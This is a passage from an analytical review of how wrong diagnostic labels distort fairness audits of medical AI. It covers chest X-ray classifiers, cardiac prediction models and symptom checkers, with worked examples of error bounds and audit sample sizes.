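Checking whether the software's errors differ between groups requires reading the reports. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) selected 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labelled "no finding", about 200 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. A radiologist read the text of each report without seeing the image or any other information about the patient. Only 64.1% of the reports described a clear X-ray.

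The software made a similar kind of error in Brazil. For *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, two radiologists reviewed 1,000 reports labelled by CheXpert and another program combined. The programs labelled 99.3% of the clear reports "no finding", but 30.0% of the reports they gave that label did describe a finding, so those patients were put in the healthy class.

In Boston, however, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in label accuracy between women and men or between ethnic groups. With roughly 600 reports for each sex and 400 for each ethnic group, they could have missed differences of about five points between the sexes and seven between ethnic groups. Accuracy did differ by age, with the least accurate labels for patients over 80 and the most accurate for those aged 18 to 40. The software's errors therefore poorly explain the high underdiagnosis rates among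 younger patients, whose labels were more accurate. They could help explain why the models ranked patients over 80 less accurately.

In the experiment described earlier, the gap between Black and White patients shrank when Khosravi and colleagues replaced the software's labels, which suggests that the software plays a somewhat larger role.

Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2021 study, also looked for evidence that didn't depend on the reports. If a model wrongly gives many sick Black patients a clear score, more of them should die in hospital than White patients with the same score. At a given score, patients recorded as "Other" ethnicity died more often, but there was otherwise no significant difference by ethnicity. The scores were also about equally well calibrated against the "no finding" labels for Black and White patients, although the underdiagnosis rate was higher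 for Black patients. The critics' explanation predicts this combination. But deaths in hospital are a crude check, since most findings on a chest X-ray are not fatal and death also depends on treatment.

None of these checks measures how often radiologists missed disease in each group, so the central claim about clinical bias remains untested. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues showed that a shared cut-off leaves more recorded disease undetected in some groups, a result later tests reproduced for Black patients, but they did not show that biased labels were the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues identified a simpler explanation, which the resampling supports for race and "no finding", without establishing that the labels are equally accurate in every group.

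One earlier result counts against prevalence as a complete explanation. *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared sensitivity between groups for 14 labels in the same three datasets. It found gaps in all three, but the size of a gap did not correlate significantly with the group's share of the disease cases.

### Demographic shortcuts

Later researchers asked whether the models rely on patients' demographics. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that networks can detect a patient's race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, and that body-mass index, one possible clue, barely predicts race (AUROC 0.55). A disease model might therefore use race as a shortcut, a pattern that helps predict the labels but has no clinical basis.

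In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR to predict "no finding" or one of three conditions. Like Jones and colleagues, they tested how well each model's frozen features predicted the patient's age, race or sex. Models whose features predicted these attributes better also had larger gaps between groups. For "no finding", the correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined. Gaps between the oldest and youngest adults reached 30 percentage points.

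A correlation of this kind does not prove that the models use the information. Glocker and colleagues had already shown this problem with a network trained only on everyday photographs, not X-rays. A classifier could predict race from that network's features about as well as from those of a disease model (AUROC 0.78 for Black patients in both cases). A model's features can therefore contain information about race that has no effect on its diagnoses. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the same distinction in newer models.

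Yang and colleagues provided better evidence that models use demographic information by training models to ignore it. The gaps between groups shrank or closed on patients from the same hospital, with little loss of AUROC. But as the gaps in error rates for "no finding" shrank, the gaps in calibration grew. This would happen whether a model had used age to reflect a real difference in disease or to reproduce a difference in labelling, because the researchers measured calibration against the recorded labels. The experiment shows that demographic information contributes to the gaps, but it cannot show whether the information is misleading.

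A model's fairness at one hospital also did not reliably predict its fairness at another. When the researchers tested the models on X-rays from other collections, the models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere for five of the 16 combinations of condition and patient characteristic. A "no finding" model trained at Stanford had almost no gap by sex on Stanford patients, but on Boston patients it underdiagnosed women more than men, by 3.2 percentage points. Selecting the models that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller gaps at new sites than selecting those with the smallest gaps at the training site.

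These results support the critics' view that a measured gap depends on both the model and the set of patients. They also make it less reassuring when a developer finds equal error rates at one hospital.

### Vision-language models and radiologists

The objection about shared label errors is weaker if the test labels come from experts who read the images. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, used such labels to test CheXzero, a model that learned by matching the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR to their reports, without any disease labels. To look for pneumonia, it compares an image with two statements, one that the patient has pneumonia and one that the patient does not. Training without labels avoids the errors of labelling software, but if a radiologist left a disease out of a report, the model still doesn't learn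 that the X-ray shows it.

The researchers compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images that other radiologists had labeled. CheXzero was about as accurate as the three radiologists, or more accurate, at detecting pleural effusion, lung opacity and a widening of the central chest. For all three findings, its underdiagnosis rate differed more than theirs did between women and men, older and younger patients, and Black and White patients.

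This is the most direct comparison of a model with clinicians in the dispute, but the test set has only 666 images. Black patients account for about 5% of CheXpert. If the test set has the same mix, it contains about 36 images of Black patients, and only those with the finding in question count towards the underdiagnosis rate. The paper reports P values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which a test set of this size cannot support. They almost certainly come from comparing 1,000 resampled versions of the same test set, which makes a difference look far more certain than the number of patients allows. The reference labels also came from radiologists, who may make some of the same errors as the three radiologists judged against those labels.

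Tests on larger datasets found broadly similar gaps by age and sex. Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero for 48 findings on 39,053 images from a Spanish hospital, which physicians had labelled by hand. Underdiagnosis rates differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 findings, and between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 by more than 20 points for 45. Errors by labelling software cannot explain these gaps, because physicians labelled the images. Differences in how disease looks at different ages could still explain the age gaps, and some findings had little more than 100 images.

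Training without labels did not consistently make CheXzero fairer. Its gaps were smaller than a conventional network's on Boston patients but generally larger on patients from elsewhere. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* similarly found that the internal features of one large pretrained model differed more between women and men, and between racial groups, than those of a conventional CheXpert model. All of these models are old as of late 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence of how large the gaps are in current models.

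Researchers still use the 2021 study's measure, though they have moved on from its models. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) used it to evaluate training on synthetic X-rays, which reduced the gap in underdiagnosis rates between the best- and worst-served groups by 19.3% on average. The main lesson of *Who Gets Missed in the Tail* (2026), which concerns rare findings, is that researchers should report the gap along with the number of cases in each group, the uncertainty, the extra work that a lower cut-off would create and the rule that sets the cut-off. Studies in this dispute have used different rules, so the sizes of their gaps are not directly comparable. The 2021 study chose the cut-off with the highest F1 score, Glocker and colleagues fixed the overall false positive rate at 20%, and the CheXzero study maximised the sum of sensitivity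 and specificity.

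## Cardiac prediction models: error rates in women and men

If clinicians miss more heart disease in women and developers train models on the resulting records, the models should miss more of it in women too. Some cardiac models do have a higher false negative rate in women, but this gap can also arise because the training data include few women, the inputs carry less information about women's disease, or a single cut-off does not suit both sexes.

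### Two public datasets

Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, reviewed 60 papers on models for heart failure and found only three that pointed out sex differences in performance. They then rebuilt published models on two public datasets. The first has 299 patients with heart failure, 105 of them women (35%), and the model predicts which patients died. The second covers coronary artery disease and, judging by the sizes of its training sets, has about 746 patients, probably a little under a third of them women.

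The models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The researchers randomly split each dataset into training and test patients 100 times and averaged the results, using a cut-off of 50%. They also tried training on women only, on men only, and on data balanced by adding synthetic women, generated by interpolating between real ones. The table shows the false negative rates.

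| Training data | Heart failure deaths, women | Heart failure deaths, men | Coronary disease, women | Coronary disease, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 28.5% | 24.9% | 13.2% |
| Balanced with synthetic women | 85.3% | 67.4% | 4.8% | 12.5% |
| Women only, some synthetic | 74.0% | 66.6% | 4.0% | 23.0% |
| Men only | 78.7% | 64.7% | 22.3% | 12.2% |

With the original coronary data, the model missed sick women at almost twice the rate it missed sick men, yet its overall accuracy was nearly the same for women and men (85.5% and 85.8%).

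No remedy worked in both datasets. Balancing the heart failure data made the model miss most deaths in both sexes. Removing sex from the inputs narrowed the gap in the heart failure data from 7.5 to 3.8 percentage points, but slightly widened it in the coronary data. An algorithm designed to equalise error rates barely changed the heart failure gap (21 to 20 points). It cut the coronary gap from 28 to 19 points, but accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.9%.

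Balancing the coronary data reversed the gap between women and men, but the results for women are probably inflated. The model's accuracy for women also varied less between runs (a standard deviation of 2.4 points instead of 4.1), as it would if the test sets contained about twice as many women. Some test patients were therefore probably synthetic, and a model can easily classify a synthetic patient if it has trained on the real patients whose data were used to generate her.

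The gap between women and men in the heart failure data may exist because the inputs predict death less well in women. Men who died were on average 8.1 years older than men who survived, while the difference among women was 3.6 years. The ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, was 8.2 points lower in men who died than in men who survived, while the difference among women was 4.4 points. Missed diagnoses cannot explain the gap, because the label is death, and a difference in death rates cannot explain it either, because 32% of both women and men died.

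Chance could also explain the gap. Only 34 women died, so a typical test set included about ten of them, and a 7.5-point gap is equivalent to less than one woman. Straw and colleagues report very small P values, but these come from comparing 100 runs that all reuse the same 299 patients.

The coronary label probably does not depend on a clinician's impression either. The second dataset is named after the Cleveland data, which define disease as at least 50% narrowing of a coronary artery on angiography, according to *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* (Mihan, Pandey and Van Spall, 2024). Clinicians decided who had angiography, so underdiagnosis could have kept some sick women out of the dataset, but it would not have mislabeled those included. The best-known measurements of a sex gap in cardiac models are therefore poor evidence for label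 bias.

### Few women in the data, or different physiology

If the gap exists because the training data include too few women, training on more women should make the model more accurate for them. *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance* (Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG) to find hearts that pump weakly. The label was an ejection fraction below 40%, measured by echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart). The researchers trained the model on men only, on women only and on both, with the same number of ECGs each time.

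| AUROC | Trained on men only | Trained on women only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.882 | 0.864 | 0.875 |
| Men | 0.891 | 0.858 | 0.880 |

Training on women alone gave the lowest AUROC for both sexes, so a lack of women in the training data did not harm performance in women here. Weak pumping may have been less common in women, which would have left the model fewer cases to learn from.

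The experiment has two limits. Before this training, the model had learned general features from 983,200 other ECGs, which the researchers did not restrict by sex. A model trained from scratch might depend more on having women in its data. The comparison by sex measures how well the model ranks patients, so it does not show whether a single cut-off for both sexes would miss more women.

Physiology is the more likely cause when a model performs worse in women despite having plenty of women in its training data. *CoAt-Mixer*, a 2023 model that detects thickened heart muscle on an ECG, was trained separately on each sex. Its AUROC was 0.772 for women and 0.826 for men, although more of the cases were women. *Towards artificial intelligence-based learning health system for population-level mortality prediction using electrocardiograms* also reports slightly better performance in men for ECG models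 that predict death. Missed diagnoses cannot make those models' labels wrong, because the labels record deaths.

ECGs differ enough between women and men that a model trained by Karabayir, Celik and colleagues (*Electrocardiographic sex index*, 2025) identified patients' sex with an AUROC of 0.947. An ECG model could therefore learn label bias against women without being given patients' sex.

However, different physiology need not lead to a performance gap between women and men. In *Deep learning algorithm for detection of acute heart failure* (2025), the best ECG model had an AUROC of 0.997 in both sexes. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (2026) tested three general-purpose AI models on X-rays of enlarged hearts. AUROC was 0.013 to 0.030 higher in men, and sensitivity differed little.

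### Shared cut-offs

A shared cut-off can also put men at a disadvantage. *Development of a Non-Invasive Machine-Learned Point-of-Care Rule-Out Test for Coronary Artery Disease* describes a test that needed a cut-off of 0.482 to detect 90% of women with the disease and 0.361 to detect 90% of men with it. With 0.482 for everyone, the test would have missed more men with the disease. It used a separate cut-off for each sex, which gave 90% sensitivity in both and a specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the test clears) of 61% in women and 54% in men.

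The choice of cut-off cannot explain a difference in AUROC. *An interpretable LightGBM model for predicting coronary heart disease* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 64% in women and 78% in men, and an AUROC of 0.79 in women and 0.85 in men. Changing the cut-off for women could raise their sensitivity, but it would cause more false alarms than men would have at the same sensitivity. In the coronary data that Straw and colleagues used, AUROC was also lower in women, by about 0.04.

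Random missed diagnoses and a true difference in how common the disease is can both look like a badly placed cut-off. Telling these explanations apart requires labels that do not depend on whether a clinician made the diagnosis.

### What counted as disease

The studies determined who was sick in different ways, so a woman whose disease clinicians had missed would count as sick in some and healthy in others.

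| What counted as disease | Models | Would disease that clinicians missed count? |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis in the health record | Cardiovascular risk (Vanderbilt), heart failure (Stanford), atrial fibrillation (Sweden) | No |
| A cardiologist's routine report | Echocardiography software | No |
| A measurement on an echocardiogram | Weak pumping, aortic stenosis | Yes, if the patient had an echocardiogram |
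| Expert review of recorded heart attacks | ECG model for blocked arteries | No |
| Expert review of everyone with raised troponin | CoDE-ACS | Yes, if troponin was above the limit for the patient's sex |

Mihan and colleagues describe a study in which Li and colleagues (2023) used the health records of 109,490 outpatients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center to predict cardiovascular disease within ten years. The machine-learning models had lower sensitivity in women than in men, by about 12 percentage points for a deep learning model. Removing sex and race from the inputs did not significantly help. Resampling the data to even out the proportion of cases reduced the gap by sex but also lowered accuracy somewhat. Resampling would reduce the gap whether women really had less disease or clinicians had recorded less of it.

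Other models tested on recorded diagnoses show no such gap. Mihan and colleagues also describe a Stanford model that predicts heart failure from an ECG and performed slightly worse in men. Its performance differed far more by age, with an AUROC of 0.80 in younger patients and 0.66 in older ones. *A machine learning model to simplify recognition of patients with atrial fibrillation* (2026), a Swedish study, reports separate models for women and men in two age groups, with sensitivity between 76% and 80% in all four. Neither result rules out label bias, since any women whose disease doctors overlooked would count as healthy in the test.

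A cardiologist's reading has the same weakness. *Evaluating sex bias in artificial intelligence-based echocardiographic analysis* (Fredlund Blixt and Bjällmark, 2026) compared commercial software with routine reports for 95 women and 88 men. The software's errors were similar in women and men for five of seven measurements, larger in men for one and larger in women for another. The software therefore agreed with cardiologists about equally well in both sexes, but it would also do so if the software and the cardiologists overlooked the same signs in women.

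When echocardiograms supply the labels, a model that flags an undiagnosed patient can be scored as correct. In *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* (2025), an ECG model for aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, had lower specificity in women than in men at every age, so it raised false alarms more often among women without the condition. Missed diagnoses in the training labels would tend to produce fewer false alarms.

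### Heart attack models with expert-reviewed labels

In *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* (2023), Doudesis, Lee and colleagues built CoDE-ACS, which combines troponin with age, sex, symptoms and other clinical information into a score from 0 to 100. They trained it on the expert-reviewed diagnoses of 10,038 patients from the Scottish troponin trial, 48% of them women.

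If the developers had instead used diagnoses from the hospitals' older test, the training data would have labeled about a fifth of the women with type 1 heart attacks as healthy, compared with only 4% of the men. The trial has both sets of results for the same patients, so researchers could train one model on each set and directly measure how much the missed diagnoses harm women.

Doudesis and colleagues tested CoDE-ACS on 3,629 women and 6,657 men from other studies. A low score ruled out a heart attack about equally well in both sexes. A high score was less reliable in women, since 67.5% of women with high scores had a heart attack, compared with 78.5% of men. The researchers suggest that women in these studies may have had a lower chance of a heart attack, or that how the studies enrolled patients distorted the comparison. Either way, the difference means extra false alarms in women rather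 than extra missed cases.

Troponin is both an input to the model and part of the definition of a heart attack, so the test is not fully independent even with good labels. A woman whose troponin stayed below the female limit would count as healthy whatever her symptoms.

Expert review also helps less if it starts from recorded diagnoses. *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) tested an ECG model on 24,511 patients with chest pain at Swedish emergency departments. The model detected 52% of the 467 heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, while the standard ECG criteria detected 23%. Experts decided which heart attacks involved a blockage, but they reviewed only patients whose records already showed a heart attack. The main results combine women and men, so they don't show whether the model misses these heart attacks more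 often in women.

### Heart damage after surgery

A lower recorded rate of heart muscle injury in women can remain unexplained, as it does with a model from Tübingen, Germany. *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery* (Sailer, Sari-Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) used 9,824 operations after which the hospital had measured troponin. Women accounted for 46% of the operations. Injury was recorded after 26% of the women's operations and 31% of the men's.

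Sailer and colleagues say they cannot tell whether women had fewer injuries or the hospital detected fewer of them. The definition of injury could contribute to the difference. The paper gives a limit of 40 nanograms per litre and no separate limit for women, so some women with a moderate rise may be labelled "no injury".

The hospital also measured troponin less often in women, after 2.7% of their surgical stays compared with 4.0% of men's. These figures come from the paper's counts and are not adjusted for age or type of operation. Sailer and colleagues left out untested patients instead of labelling them healthy, so this difference did not itself create wrong labels. But the women in the data are a selected group, and their injury rate may differ from that of untested women.

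The model performed about equally well in women and men. That result does not help explain the lower rate, because the researchers used the same troponin limit to label the test patients.

### Symptom checkers

Symptom checkers are apps and websites that suggest diagnoses from the symptoms a person enters. In *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026) entered each of four invented cases into Ada Health, Isabel Healthcare and Docus AI twice, once for a man and once for a woman of the same age.

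For a patient with chest pressure, Isabel listed a heart attack first for the man and third for the woman. For a patient with fatigue, jaw ache and nausea but no chest pressure, it listed a heart attack third for the man and first for the woman. In the case without chest pressure, Docus rated acute coronary syndrome as highly likely for the man and moderately likely for the woman. Its explanation described such symptoms as especially common in males when the patient was a man, and in women when the patient was a woman. Ada estimated the chance of a heart attack in this case at 6% for the man and 3% for the woman.

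These differences could be partly random, since Khan and Paasche-Orlow ran each case only once and always entered the man first. The patients were also invented, so there is no true disease status to check the estimates against. If heart attacks are less common in women of that age, a somewhat lower estimate for the woman could be correct.

Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2024) entered the symptoms of 100 real patients with confirmed heart attacks, 24 of them women, into eight symptom checkers (*Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers*). On average, the tools listed a heart attack as the first diagnosis for 46% of the women and 49% of the men, and among the top five for 67% of the women and 82% of the men.

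Much of the gap came from patients with atypical symptoms. For these patients, the tools ranked a heart attack first in 10% of results for women and 31% for men, compared with 55% for women and 52% for men when symptoms were typical. But only five women had atypical symptoms, so the 10% represents four correct results out of 40.

Wrong labels are only one possible reason for these failures. Wallace and colleagues note that some symptom checkers reportedly rely on hand-written decision trees and use AI only to interpret what the user types. Such a tool may never have trained on patients' diagnoses, in which case correcting hospital records would not change its answers.

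## What a fairness audit can and cannot detect when labels are wrong

Auditors normally compare a model's output with the recorded labels, so errors in the labels become errors in the audit. In the illustrative population, the records list 300 of 1,000 sick women and 50 of 1,000 sick men as disease-free. Suppose a model flags 80% of recorded cases, 40% of unrecorded cases and 5% of healthy people in both sexes. The model might flag unrecorded cases less often because their symptoms are atypical, or because it was trained on records that miss such cases.

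| | Women | Women flagged | Men | Men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, recorded as sick | 700 | 560 | 950 | 760 |
| Sick, recorded as disease-free | 300 | 120 | 50 | 20 |
| Healthy | 9,000 | 450 | 9,000 | 450 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,130 | 10,000 | 1,230 |

Auditors who have only the records cannot separate the second row from the third. They see 9,300 women recorded as not having the disease, 570 of whom the model flags, and 9,050 men recorded as not having it, 470 of whom the model flags.

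| | Women, measured | Women, true | Men, measured | Men, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% (560 of 700) | 68% (680 of 1,000) | 80% (760 of 950) | 78% (780 of 1,000) |
| False positive rate | 6.1% (570 of 9,300) | 5.0% (450 of 9,000) | 5.2% (470 of 9,050) | 5.0% (450 of 9,000) |
| Share of flagged patients who are sick | 50% (560 of 1,130) | 60% (680 of 1,130) | 62% (760 of 1,230) | 63% (780 of 1,230) |

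The auditors would find equal sensitivity, although the model misses 32% of sick women and 22% of sick men. They would also find more false alarms among women and conclude that the model overdiagnoses them. But 120 of the 570 apparent false alarms are sick women whom the clinicians missed and the model caught. If a developer responded by raising the cut-off for women, the model would miss even more sick women.

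### The general case

Write s₁ for the share of recorded cases that the model flags, s₀ for the share of unrecorded cases that it flags, and ρ for the group's miss rate. If the records never list a healthy person as sick, then

measured sensitivity = s₁,

true sensitivity = (1 − ρ) × s₁ + ρ × s₀.

Measured sensitivity is therefore too high by ρ × (s₁ − s₀). In the example, that is 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percentage points for women and 0.05 × 0.40 = 2 points for men.

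The false positive rate depends on how many of the people recorded as disease-free are actually sick. Call that share w, and the true false positive rate f. Then

measured false positive rate = f + w × (s₀ − f).

If the true prevalence is π, then w = ρπ / (1 − π + ρπ), which is 3.2% for women and 0.6% for men. The measured false positive rate is too high whenever the model flags unrecorded cases more often than healthy people, as any useful model should.

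If clinicians miss cases at random within a group, the model finds recorded and unrecorded cases equally often (s₀ = s₁). Measured sensitivity is then accurate, but the measured false positive rate is still too high. In this population, a model that flagged 80% of sick people and 5% of healthy people among both women and men would be fair. Auditors would measure false positive rates of 7.4% for women and 5.4% for men, however, and the model would fail a test of equalized odds.

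If unrecorded cases are harder for the model to detect than recorded ones, measured sensitivity is too high, as in the opening example. This is plausible when clinicians and the model rely on the same signs. Measured sensitivity can also be too low. Some patients may lack a diagnosis because they could not afford care, and their disease may be advanced and easy to detect. The model would then detect a larger share of the unrecorded cases than of the recorded ones.

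Even a low rate of false diagnoses changes the result considerably, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. Suppose the records also listed 1% of the healthy women (90 people) as sick, and the model flagged 5% of those 90. Women's measured sensitivity would fall from 80% to about 71%, close to the true 68%, but only because the two kinds of label error happened to offset each other.

A calibration audit can fail in the same way. When clinicians miss a fraction ρ of women's cases at random, a well-fitted model predicts (1 − ρ) times their true risk. If ρ is 30%, then 10% of the women given a score of 10% have a recorded diagnosis, so the score looks accurate even though 14.3% of them are sick.

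### Age and label quality in breast MRI

In these examples, wrong labels hide a gap in sensitivity. They can also exaggerate a gap, as *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* found with real label errors. The study used breast MRI scans of 1,506 patients with cancer. Each scan had two tumour outlines, one from expert radiologists and one from an automated system. The automated outlines were worse for younger patients, who got a high-quality outline about 70% as often as older patients.

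The researchers trained a model on equal numbers of patients from three age groups and scored it against both sets of outlines. The scores measure overlap, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

| Age group | Scored against automated outlines | Scored against expert outlines |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and under | 0.694 | 0.730 |
| 40 to 55 | 0.710 | 0.733 |
| 55 and over | 0.750 | 0.770 |
| Gap between youngest and oldest groups | 0.056 | 0.040 |

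The automated outlines made the gap look 40% larger than it was, which the researchers call a "biased ruler" effect. The model lost points wherever it disagreed with a bad outline, even if it was right, and the youngest group had the most bad outlines. Petersen and colleagues describe the same effect for random errors in a classifier's test labels. The group with noisier labels appears to get worse predictions, although the model may be equally accurate for both groups.

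So the direction of the audit's error depends partly on whether the model shares the labels' mistakes, as the chest X-ray critics argued.

The researchers also tried to find out why the model did worse on younger patients. When they gave every age group the same mix of 143 easy and 206 hard cases, the gap stayed at 0.036. They concluded that younger patients' tumours are harder to outline for reasons that case counts do not capture. Tumours in the youngest group were on average 66% larger than those in the oldest, and varied more in size.

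Their test of label quality is less convincing. They replaced the best-rated group of training outlines with automated ones for either the younger or the older patients, and reported no meaningful effect. But the automated outlines for these cases were already good, so the swap changed little. After the swap for older patients, the gap was 0.057, about as large as the gap they regard as misleading. With 349 patients per group, each gap has a standard error of about 0.016, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect.

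### Why the records alone cannot settle the question

The breast MRI researchers could measure the distortion because they had expert outlines. Auditors who have only the recorded labels and the model's output can count four things in each group. Among women in the illustrative population, the model flagged 560 with a recorded diagnosis and did not flag 140, and it flagged 570 without a recorded diagnosis and did not flag 8,730. Each of the following possibilities fits those counts exactly.

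| Unrecorded cases | Of these, flagged | True prevalence | True sensitivity | True false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7% | 80% | 6.1% |
| 300 | 0 | 10% | 56% | 6.3% |
| 300 | 120 | 10% | 68% | 5.0% |
| 300 | 240 | 10% | 80% | 3.7% |
| 300 | 300 | 10% | 86% | 3.0% |

Here both the miss rate and the true sensitivity are non-identifiable, meaning that different values of them would produce exactly the same data. A recorded prevalence of 7% among women could mean that 10% have the disease and 30% of those cases go unrecorded, or that 7% have it and every case is recorded. Collecting more records would make the estimated proportions more precise, but it would not help distinguish between these explanations.

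If the auditors knew the true prevalence, perhaps from a screening survey, they could rule out the first row of the table but not the other four. They would know how many cases the records miss, but not how many of those the model finds.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Auditors can still calculate how wrong their figures could be. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derive the highest and lowest true error rates for any assumed number of hidden cases. The limits come from the two extreme possibilities: the model flags either none of the hidden cases or all of them. In terms of the miss rate,

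(1 − ρ) × s₁ ≤ true sensitivity ≤ (1 − ρ) × s₁ + ρ.

These bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions. For a measured sensitivity of 80%, they are as follows.

| Assumed miss rate | Lowest true sensitivity | Highest true sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 5% | 76% | 81% |
| 10% | 72% | 82% |
| 20% | 64% | 84% |
| 30% | 56% | 86% |

When labels miss 30% of cases in women and 5% in men, the model's true sensitivity for women could be anywhere from 25 percentage points below its true sensitivity for men to 10 points above it. These bounds alone do not show which sex the model serves worse.

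The range narrows if we also assume that the model finds unrecorded cases no more often than recorded ones. The true sensitivity for women is then at most the measured 80%, and at least 56%. Fogliato and colleagues think this assumption is unlikely to fail in criminal justice, which they studied. In medicine, whether it holds would depend on why the diagnoses are missing.

Auditors can also estimate how much label bias would change their conclusion. If a model's measured sensitivity is 80% in both groups but it finds unrecorded cases half as often as recorded ones, its true sensitivity differs between the groups by 4 points for every 10-point difference in the share of cases the labels miss. In the Scottish trial, the older troponin test missed 20% of cases in women and 4% in men. Labels based on that test would produce a gap of 6.4 points.

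Fogliato and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its label is rearrest, so people who reoffend without being caught are counted as not having reoffended, much as patients with missed disease are counted as healthy. For simplicity, the researchers assumed that only White defendants had reoffended without being rearrested.

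The measured false negative rate was 48% for White defendants, higher than for Black defendants. The true rate for White defendants would be lower than 48% only if the tool flagged more than 52% of the hidden reoffenders. If it flagged fewer, the true gap between the groups would be larger than the measured one. The measured AUROC was about 0.69 for both groups, but if 5% of White defendants were hidden reoffenders, the true AUROC for White defendants could be between 0.63 and 0.76.

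Very few unrecorded cases could reverse some audit findings. COMPAS passed a test of whether its scores meant the same for both races, but it would fail if the records missed 20 reoffenders who all had a score of 8 out of 10. When the researchers limited how heavily the missed cases could concentrate in one score, 30 were enough. In sentencing data from Pennsylvania, a tool that appeared to overestimate White offenders' risk would pass the same kind of test if the records missed 6.9% of White reoffenders.

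These are worst cases, chosen to do the most damage with the fewest errors. They show that a few label errors can change an audit's result, but not that the result is wrong.

The method does show that a model's true sensitivity and true false positive rate cannot both be higher than measured, provided the model flags recorded cases at a higher rate than people without a recorded diagnosis. True sensitivity is higher than measured only if the model flags hidden cases at a higher rate than recorded ones. It then also flags hidden cases at a higher rate than other people without a recorded diagnosis, so the true false positive rate is lower than measured.

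In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of analysis into software that calculates bounds for many fairness measures and several forms of data bias. The software reproduced the earlier COMPAS bounds. When they assumed that label errors do not depend on patients' or defendants' features, the bounds on the false negative rate shrank to a single value, as the formula for random misses predicts. They warn that an unrealistic assumption like this gives a false sense of security, and recommend running the analysis with few assumptions first.

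They then tested models on 14 standard fairness datasets, from areas such as lending, criminal justice and university admissions. Small amounts of bias were often enough to make a fairness result uninformative. In one dataset, when they allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of people to be missing from the data, the worst-case gap in error rates reached the largest possible value.

The most robust measure was demographic parity, which compares the share of each group that the model flags. Label errors cannot distort it because it does not use test labels. In the illustrative population, the model flags 11.3% of women and 12.3% of men. But auditors can learn little about underdiagnosis from this comparison unless they also know how common the disease is in each group. Label errors most distorted the measures that compare how often a flag is correct. In the illustrative population,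 the measured gap between women and men is 12 percentage points, while the true gap is 3.

### Later outcomes

Bounds depend on an assumed miss rate, but later events can provide evidence of missed disease. If many people recorded as healthy go on to have heart attacks or die, some of them were probably sick already.

Suppose that 25% of the unrecorded cases in the illustrative population and 4% of the healthy people die or have a heart attack within a year. These are the rates from the Edinburgh troponin study, applied here to both sexes.

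| People recorded as disease-free | Unrecorded cases | Share with a later event |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged by the model (570) | 120 | 8.4% |
| Men flagged by the model (470) | 20 | 4.9% |
| Women not flagged (8,730) | 180 | 4.4% |
| Men not flagged (8,580) | 30 | 4.1% |

If the records missed nobody, all four shares would be 4%. The 8.4% among flagged women would therefore be evidence that many of the model's apparent false alarms are real cases, which would correct the impression that the model overdiagnoses women.

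The women whom both the clinicians and the model missed are much harder to detect this way. They are only 2% of the unflagged women and raise the event rate by 0.4 points. The rate would rise as much if the unflagged women were slightly older or less healthy.

Later outcomes have other weaknesses. Treatment may prevent the event, and death has many causes besides the disease. The outcome's labels can also be biased. If clinicians miss women's first heart attacks, they may miss later ones too, so death is a safer outcome to use than a recorded heart attack.

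### How many cases a checked sample needs

The most direct solution is to have experts determine the true disease status of a sample of patients, which must include people recorded as disease-free. If they rechecked only recorded cases, they would find a sensitivity of 80% again.

Sensitivity depends only on sick patients, so the precision of the audit depends on how many of them the sample contains. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, use a standard formula for the smallest gap that an audit can reliably detect:

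detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n),

where n is the number of cases in the smaller group and p is the typical rate. The factor 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. For two groups of equal size and a typical sensitivity of 73%, midway between the true figures for women and men, the formula gives these numbers.

| Gap in sensitivity | Sick patients needed per group | Patients to check per group at 10% prevalence |
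|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 80 | 800 |
| 15 points | 140 | 1,400 |
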